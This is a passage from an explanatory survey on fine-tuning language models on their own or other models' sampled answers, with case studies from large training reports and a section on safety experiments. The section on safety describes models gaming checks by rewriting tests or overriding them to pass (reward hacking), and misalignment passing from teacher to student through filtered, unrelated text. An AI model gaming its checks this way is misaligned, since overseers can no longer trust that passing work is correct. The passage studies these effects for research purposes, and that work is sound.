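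The choice of prompt made a larger difference. Across the experiments, one dataset took between 8 GPU days (SmolLM2 writing tables) and more than 15 GPU months (Gemma 3 27B following ReWire's prompt) to compute. ReWire's complicated instructions were an exception to the rule about size, since Gemma 3 4B gave better results with them than Gemma 3 1B (14.6 compared with 13.7).

These findings may not extend to fine-tuning on difficult problems. A model that understands a page well enough to rewrite it may still be unable to solve a competition problem. If a small model never finds the correct answer, it produces no usable training data, however many samples it generates.

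Operation counts for a single training run also leave out the compute saved by reusing rephrased web text. Any number of developers can train on FinePhrase, and if ten models are trained on it, each accounts for about 1,470 of the 14,700 hours. Self-output data is fitted to the model that generated it, so a developer who moves to a new model can reuse the questions and unit tests but has to sample the answers again.

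## Reports from large training runs

Most of the experiments so far changed one thing about the training of a fairly small model. Developers of released models train in many stages, and some describe those stages in technical reports. The reports are good evidence that developers use sampled answers at scale, and of the stage at which they use them. They provide less evidence of how much the answers help. A fair test would be an ablation, which repeats an expensive run with that one stage left out, and few developers publish one.

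### Llama 3 and the choice by reward model

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, the latest chat model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and Meta used a reward model to select the best one. A reward model is trained on people's choices between answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Meta then fine-tuned the pretrained model on the selected answers and other data, and trained it further by direct preference optimization.

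A reward model only ranks candidate answers, so it selects one even when all of them are wrong. For mathematics, the developers therefore also compared final answers and scored the individual steps. Ranking also left so many emojis, exclamation points and apologies in the early data that the developers wrote rules to reduce their number.

The 8B and 70B models improved significantly at code when they trained on data from a larger model. But in initial experiments, training the 405B model on its own unfiltered data didn't help and could even make it worse. The developers then ran each program through a syntax checker and through unit tests that the model had written. If a program failed, they gave the model the error and had it revise the program. This produced about one million coding dialogues, and about 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. The model could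 also rewrite the tests to fit its program, so a wrong program could still pass if the tests contained the same mistake.

A stricter filter on code answers lowered benchmark scores during the development of Llama 3, mainly because it removed a disproportionate share of the difficult prompts. Earlier versions of the model graded the answers for correctness and style, and the developers kept only those with full marks. They corrected the problem by revising answers to the hardest prompts until those answers passed. As in the smaller experiments, a precise filter is less useful if it leaves mostly easy questions.

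### DeepSeek-R1 and data from a reinforcement learning checkpoint

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a longer sequence. DeepSeek fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then trained it by reinforcement learning. The resulting model wrote several answers to each of a large set of reasoning questions. The developers kept about 600,000 correct answers and added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other work. They then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on the combined set for two or three epochs and finished with more reinforcement learning.

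A program checked the answers where possible, and the chat model DeepSeek-V3 compared the rest with reference answers. The developers also dropped responses that were hard to read because their reasoning mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, even when the answer was correct. The final set had 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, of which 395,285 were mathematics and 211,129 were code. Creating the fine-tuning data took about 5,000 of the reported 147,000 GPU hours.

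These answers are the model's own outputs only in a loose sense, because the checkpoint that wrote them was far more capable than the model trained on them, although both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The checkpoint solved 74.0% of the problems on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% at the start of a separate run that used only reinforcement learning. The base model would rarely have written such answers itself, so the retraining resembles learning from a stronger model.

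The scores after each stage were:

| Stage | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | Aider (code editing) | AlpacaEval | C-Eval (Chinese exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model fine-tuned on the first few thousand examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 6.7 | 50.1 | 85.7 |
| After the first reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 25.6 | 55.8 | 91.9 |
| Base model retrained on the 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 44.8 | 62.1 | 86.4 |
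| After the second reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 65.9 | 53.3 | 87.6 | 91.8 |

The third row shows that fine-tuning on stored answers passed on the skills the checkpoint had gained in mathematics and programming contests. It doesn't show that sampling improved on the checkpoint, since the 4.1-point gain on AIME amounts to little more than one of its 30 problems. The developers attribute the larger gains on Aider and AlpacaEval to the added software and general examples. Training also restarted from the base weights at this stage, and the model's C-Eval score fell, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the filtered answers.

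### EvoCUA and long runs of actions

Sampling takes more compute when each attempt is a long series of actions. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that look at screenshots and operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. A model wrote tens of thousands of practice tasks, each with a program that inspects the computer afterwards to check whether the agent succeeded. The agents first trained on about 1,000 runs prepared with existing models, then on their own successful runs, and finally on comparisons between good and bad actions.

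The number of attempts depends on how well the agent does at a task. The developers set rising budgets k₁, k₂, … and falling success thresholds τ₁, τ₂, …, and use

attempts = the smallest kᵢ for which the success rate over kᵢ attempts is at least τᵢ

Suppose the budgets are 4, 16 and 64 attempts and the thresholds are 75%, 40% and 5% (these values are invented). If the agent completes a task 90% of the time, sampling usually stops after four attempts and yields three or four successful runs. If it completes a task 10% of the time, sampling continues to 64 attempts and yields about six. If both tasks got 64 attempts, the easy one would yield about 58 successful runs and the hard one about six, so the rule saves compute and keeps easy tasks from dominating the data.

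A successful run can still contain useless steps, such as opening the wrong menu and closing it again. The developers use a judging model to find these steps, then mask them out of the training data. For impossible tasks, where the right response is to stop and report failure, they keep only the reasoning and the final action. Xue and colleagues found that agents trained without strict filtering of steps could click the same spot endlessly or choose conflicting actions for the same screen.

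Failed runs can also contain useful steps. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used a critic model to mark the wrong steps in failed attempts to repair software, then kept those steps in the context but excluded them from the loss. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems with tests, training only on successful runs raised the share of problems solved by 2.4%. Also training on the good steps from failed runs raised it by 3.7%, to 32.2%.

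Unusually for such a large project, Xue and colleagues published the gain from each stage. The test was OSWorld, a benchmark of about 370 computer tasks, and each figure is the gain in points over the stage before:

| Stage added | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | OpenCUA-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Larger set of possible actions | +4.84 | Not needed |
| The first 1,000 or so runs | +2.62 | +2.14 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | +3.13 | +3.69 |
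| Training on good and bad actions | +3.21 | +3.02 |
| A further cycle of the last two stages | +1.90 | +1.82 |

For the Qwen model, these gains add up to the full rise from 41.0% to 56.7%. Rejection sampling accounts for about a fifth of the rise, or 12 more tasks. That is close to the noise in a single test, particularly since slow software can make the same actions succeed once and fail the next time. The similar gain in the second model makes chance less likely. The order of the stages could also affect how much each one adds, and nobody measured the later stages without rejection sampling.

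In another test, the researchers trained an early version of OpenCUA-72B by rejection sampling alone. It gained 2.61 points over the baseline after one round with 20,000 samples and 6.79 after a second with 226,000. For the third round, they trained the original model on a million samples from all three rounds, and the gain reached 8.12. Since the data grew along with the number of rounds, the test can't separate their effects. The third round gave the best result while reusing samples from earlier agents, although Xue and colleagues insist on strictly on-policy data and suspect that older samples push training off course.

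The Qwen agent also lost general skills. Its score on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, fell from 78.1% to 68.1%. OpenCUA-72B stayed within four points of its original score on all eight general and screen-reading tests. Xue and colleagues attribute the Qwen agent's loss to the general examples they had mixed in to prevent forgetting, which lacked the long reasoning that the Qwen model normally produces. The agent's average answer on general tests shrank from 3,620 tokens to 2,514. This fits the idea that training on unfamiliar text causes forgetting, though the two models also differ in other ways.

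### What changed in 2026

Some developers still use the DeepSeek-R1 sequence. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for agents in the physical world, a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning makes four attempts at each question. The developers filter the attempts by checking the answers and favoring questions on which the attempts agree. They then retrain the clean pretrained checkpoint on the remaining attempts and use the result to start a second stage of reinforcement learning. Favoring agreement helps exclude lucky guesses, since a model that guesses among four choices gets all four attempts right only 0.4% of the time. It also disfavors hard questions, since a model that is right half the time gets all four right only 6% of the time.

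NVIDIA fine-tuned *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on stored answers from other developers' models. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a variant of it generated 3.7 million mathematics answers, GLM-5 generated the chat answers, and GPT-OSS-120B generated 3.5 million programming answers, which NVIDIA filtered by rejection sampling. For GPU programs, the filter compiled and tested several candidates and kept the fastest correct one.

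NVIDIA changed the writers again for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Kimi K3 wrote new answers to the same mathematics and science problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the proofs, and GLM-5.2 wrote the contest programs. The developers removed every reasoning answer under 5,000 tokens, a rule that would have excluded the average science answer in DeepSeek-R1's data. They report that Ultra had stopped improving after one pass through its reasoning data, while Super kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's. They suspect that Kimi K3's denser reasoning takes longer to absorb. But the model in training had changed as well, so this isn't a clean comparison of writers. (The newer report also names DeepSeek V4 Pro as Ultra's main reasoning teacher, whereas Ultra's own report lists DeepSeek-V3.2 for mathematics.)

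| Model trained | Model that wrote the stored answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, from its pretrained checkpoint | The best Llama 3 chat model so far |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the way to DeepSeek-R1 | The same base model after reinforcement learning |
| EvoCUA | Existing models at first, then earlier versions of the agent |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0, from its pretrained checkpoint | The same model after reinforcement learning |
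| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Mainly DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning | Mainly Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 |

Ultra and Super do train on their own samples, but at the end of the training sequence and without storing them as answers to imitate. NVIDIA first trains specialist versions of the model, more than ten in Ultra's case, for work such as software engineering or web search. Then, in on-policy distillation, the main model (the student) answers a question and the relevant specialist (the teacher) scores each token. The score is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, as in the MIT self-distillation method described earlier, but here the teacher is a separately trained model. Training on this score minimizes KL(student‖teacher) on average. There is no correctness filter, so wrong answers stay in the training data, and the teacher's scores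 show where they go wrong. Ultra needed only one answer per question, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports no further benefit from sampling more. Training the specialists still takes a lot of sampling.

An earlier version of Ultra is the teacher for skills without a specialist. This probably protects old skills much as the KL penalty does in the replay experiments.

DeepSeek made a similar change for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The previous model learned all its subjects together in a reinforcement learning stage, which DeepSeek entirely replaced with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists. DeepSeek compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible token at each position, because scores for the sampled tokens alone are noisy and often made training unstable. Suppose the student gives "7" a probability of 0.7 and "8" a probability of 0.3, and the teacher gives them 0.98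 and 0.02. The sampled token's score is +0.34 if the student samples "7" and −2.71 if it samples "8". The full comparison always gives a divergence of 0.58.

### An ablation of the filter

Researchers can sometimes test a single training stage without repeating the whole sequence. NVIDIA tested a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning by giving the same short fine-tuning to two versions of Super, one with that stage and one without. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, the stage raised the score on DeepSWE, a difficult software benchmark, from 6.4% to 10.4%. A similar test could compare stored answers from the model itself with answers from Kimi K3.

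In an ablation, *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned GLM-4.6, a large model built for agent work, on its own runs for 1,181 tasks, with and without a filter. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 40.5% before training, 42.1% after training on filtered runs and 20.5% after training on unfiltered ones. On SWE-bench, it scored 61.8% after training on filtered runs and 9.0% after training on unfiltered ones.

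Unfiltered training did much more damage here than in the experiments with short programs, where it lowered scores slightly or even raised them. A long run has many more steps that can go wrong, and a model that learns to issue broken commands may fail at nearly every task. Training on filtered runs gave a score 21.6 points higher than training on unfiltered runs, but only 1.6 points higher than the original model's, so nearly all of the filter's benefit came from preventing harm.

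## Safety experiments on filtered self-generated data

A correctness filter checks only part of an answer, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole text, including reasoning and habits the filter didn't check. A filter can therefore stop a model from learning broken commands while still letting it learn bad habits that don't prevent success.

If a habit is equally common in right and wrong answers, filtering leaves its frequency unchanged. If the habit helps answers pass, filtering makes it more common. Suppose a model solves a programming problem honestly on a share p of its attempts and passes by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests, on a share g. The share of kept answers that cheat is

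g / (p + g)

With g = 1%, this is 2% for a problem the model solves half the time, but 50% for one it solves 1% of the time. The data for the hardest problems therefore has the highest share of cheating.

### A small amount of cheating

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the later effects of such answers. Their task gives the model two editable files, one with a Countdown number puzzle and one with the code that tests the solution. The model can solve the puzzle, change the numbers to make it easy, or rewrite the test to accept anything. The arithmetic is easy to check separately, so the researchers know exactly which answers involve cheating.

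OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 answers, and 15,599 passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, passed by cheating. The researchers fine-tuned several models on all the passing answers, then trained them by reinforcement learning with the same test as the reward. The models hardly cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but by the end Qwen2.5-7B Instruct was cheating on 96% of the problems. It did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated with or without the fine-tuning.

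The examples also seem to have taught the Qwen model a particular way to cheat. It almost always cheated by overriding the test, whereas a smaller model that had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. A different model wrote the training answers, so this experiment didn't test training on a model's own outputs. But a model that sometimes cheats would add the same kind of answer to its own training set if the filter checked only the test result.

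### Honest answers that increase cheating

Removing every cheating answer from the training data may not stop a model from learning to cheat. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems, each with a set of tests that included a wrong one. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. The researchers used a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the question) to tell the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and the model cheated in 28% of its answers.

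The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and used a judging model to select honest ones. They inspected the data by hand and removed two or three cheating answers the judge had missed, which left 146 honest solutions. Then they deleted the system prompt and fine-tuned the same model on the questions and honest solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the trained model cheated significantly more often than the original. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training data, cheating fell.

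The reasoning in the training answers is the likely cause. Half of the answers mention the tests, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that a test is wrong. One answer discusses adding a special case for a test that wrongly expects the minimum of 10, 20 and 0 to be 20, but then gives the correct function. Such reasoning is a natural response to the system prompt but is less predictable without it, so training on it with the prompt removed teaches the model to consider cheating without being asked.

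The researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers to test whether the effect came from the visible text. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so at least part of the effect comes from something in the text that different models can learn.

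The simplest remedy, which the experiment supports, is to train with the same prompt used for sampling. Readers of the post suggested removing, rewriting or masking the reasoning, or choosing samples that don't mention the tests. A developer could also penalize suspicious reasoning, but this might teach a model to hide it. Khalifa and colleagues' remedies include inoculation prompting, which means requesting the bad behavior in the training prompt so that the model associates it with that request.

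The evidence comes only from one small programming dataset and a multiple-choice version of it. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

### Traits carried by unrelated text

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a model (the teacher) a trait by fine-tuning it or using a system prompt, such as one saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continued number sequences or wrote code or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on the remaining text. The student acquired the teacher's preference for owls, and when the teacher had been trained to behave harmfully, the student became misaligned too.

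*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the number experiment. Each teacher generated 30,000 sequences, and each student trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. A control student trained on sequences from a teacher without the trait. In the most extreme example, a Qwen2.5-7B student of a Trump-loving teacher named Donald Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control.

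A better filter would have had little signal to detect in each sequence. A simple classifier trained to tell a panda-preferring teacher model's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, a bias can still add up over 10,000 sequences even if it is too faint to detect in one.

The effect varied widely between traits and models. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Some students even became less likely to name the teacher's favorite animal. Training on sequences from animal-loving teachers also reduced how often Qwen gave a proper answer to questions about its favorite animal, from 99% of the time to about half. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can strengthen a different trait in the student more than it strengthens the same one, so testing only for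 the original trait can miss the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect also depends on how the student is trained. It was strongest at intermediate values of the LoRA rank r, which limits the complexity of the weight correction, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. The table lists how often students of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves when asked about their own preferences. The original Qwen model did so 8.9% of the time.

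| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | The same | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| "You are Qwen…" | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | The same | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| None | None | 19.9% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

(The rates without a system prompt may need a different baseline, since the prompt alone can change which animal a model prefers.)

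Subliminal learning looks fragile in these results, but it could still occur in practice. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method, and developers often use the same system prompt in training and in the finished product. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains the weights.

### When self-output data carry this risk

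According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning appears most consistently when the teacher and student derive from the same model. A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has slightly different weights, θ + δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small weight change into the resulting change in the network's outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by Jδ. A gradient step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying this change by δ measures how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

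δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from a different model, δ no longer leads from its weights to the teacher's, and the argument fails. The calculation covers only small changes, and it doesn't explain why the effect should disappear when all the weights are trained. It applies to a prompted teacher only if the prompt acts much like a small change in the weights.

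A model trained on its own answers always meets the condition of a shared starting point. But if nobody has altered the model or given it a special prompt, δ is zero and it has no new trait to pass on. Filtering can still make an existing habit, such as cheating, more common. The risk of subliminal learning arises mainly when the model that writes the answers differs from the one that trains on them.

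That happens in several of the methods described earlier. In DeepSeek-R1, for example, a checkpoint trained by reinforcement learning generated answers used to train the base model. If reinforcement learning had given the checkpoint an unwanted trait, checking the final answers would not have removed it. Hints, rephrasing and requests for a different solution change the prompt during sampling, but the training data omit these changes. There is no evidence that these prompts cause harm, but a developer who uses them can't assume that the data reflect only the model's ordinary behavior.

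Having the student write its own answers doesn't remove the risk if an altered teacher scores them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teachers misaligned by training them on harmful responses to narrow kinds of request, such as medical advice. Students from the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. Misalignment transferred more strongly through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own answers, than when students imitated text the teacher had written. NVIDIA and DeepSeek now use on-policy distillation with their specialists. An aligned teacher could also restore a misaligned model's good behavior this way. The experiments used LoRA, so Nief and colleagues' doubts about full training may apply to them as well.

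### Can a model's own answers preserve its safety training?

Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether this comes from the content of the answers or from fine-tuning itself. They took 14,624 questions from each of two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained one set of models on the datasets' own answers and another on answers generated by the starting model, Llama 3.2 1B. Then they measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each trained model fulfilled.

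With both Alpaca and Dolly, the model complied with harmful requests much less often after training on its own answers than after training on the original ones. One pass through the self-generated Dolly data made the model slightly safer than it was before training, but after five passes it was slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues describe the original answers as human-written, but an OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's, so how unfamiliar the answers are to the model seems to matter more than whether a human wrote them.

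This is the most direct evidence that self-output data protects safety behavior. The researchers did five training runs per condition, which makes the result more reliable than a single comparison, because changing only the random seed in one recipe moved the share of unsafe requests fulfilled from 73% to 82%. But the experiment covers one small model, and the researchers don't describe any correctness filter, so it tests the benefit of familiar text without the effects of filtering.

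Wu and colleagues' test of harmful requests can't settle the question. They gave models requests from AdvBench, a set of blunt instructions to do harm, and had GPT-4.1 judge the replies:

| Gemma 2 IT 2B | Refused | Gave a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.46% | 0.96% |
| After training on reference code | 98.84% | 0.58% |
| After training on masked reference code | 98.65% | 0.76% |

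Wu and colleagues give the number of requests as 500, but the refusal rates match 512, 514 and 513 refusals out of 520, so the models differ by one or two requests. Training on reference code did not reduce safety, so there was no loss for another method to prevent, and the test included no model trained on self-output data. The result suggests that training on a few hundred short programs does little to weaken refusals of obviously harmful requests. Other narrow tasks may weaken refusals more, since Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on GSM8K solutions compromised Llama 2's safety.

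*Retaining by Doing* included self-output data and two sets of safety questions. But Chen and colleagues averaged the safety scores with those for mathematics and other skills, so it is unclear whether the large losses they found after training on data sampled once included a loss of safety.

Fresh samples may protect a model better than stored ones when safety is the training target. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) used the kind of self-distillation described earlier, but gave the teacher safety instructions instead of a demonstration. The model learns the behavior that the instructions produce and doesn't need them later. Across five model sizes, the method gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training on the model's stored answers or on another model's, with the largest advantage for small models.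 *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can improve reasoning without degrading safety.

Training a model on its own answers can also make it more compliant. Safety training often makes models refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, so developers add examples of helpful answers. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), replacing outside examples with verified answers from Qwen3-8B itself cut such refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% under one training recipe and from 25.2% to 4.4% under another, but harmful responses rose modestly.

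A model's own answers to risky questions are not always safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a model's self-generated safety examples to preserve its safeguards during fine-tuning on other tasks. Some of the answers complied with requests that a separate safety model classified as unsafe. Revising those answers and keeping them in the training data preserved safety better than discarding them.
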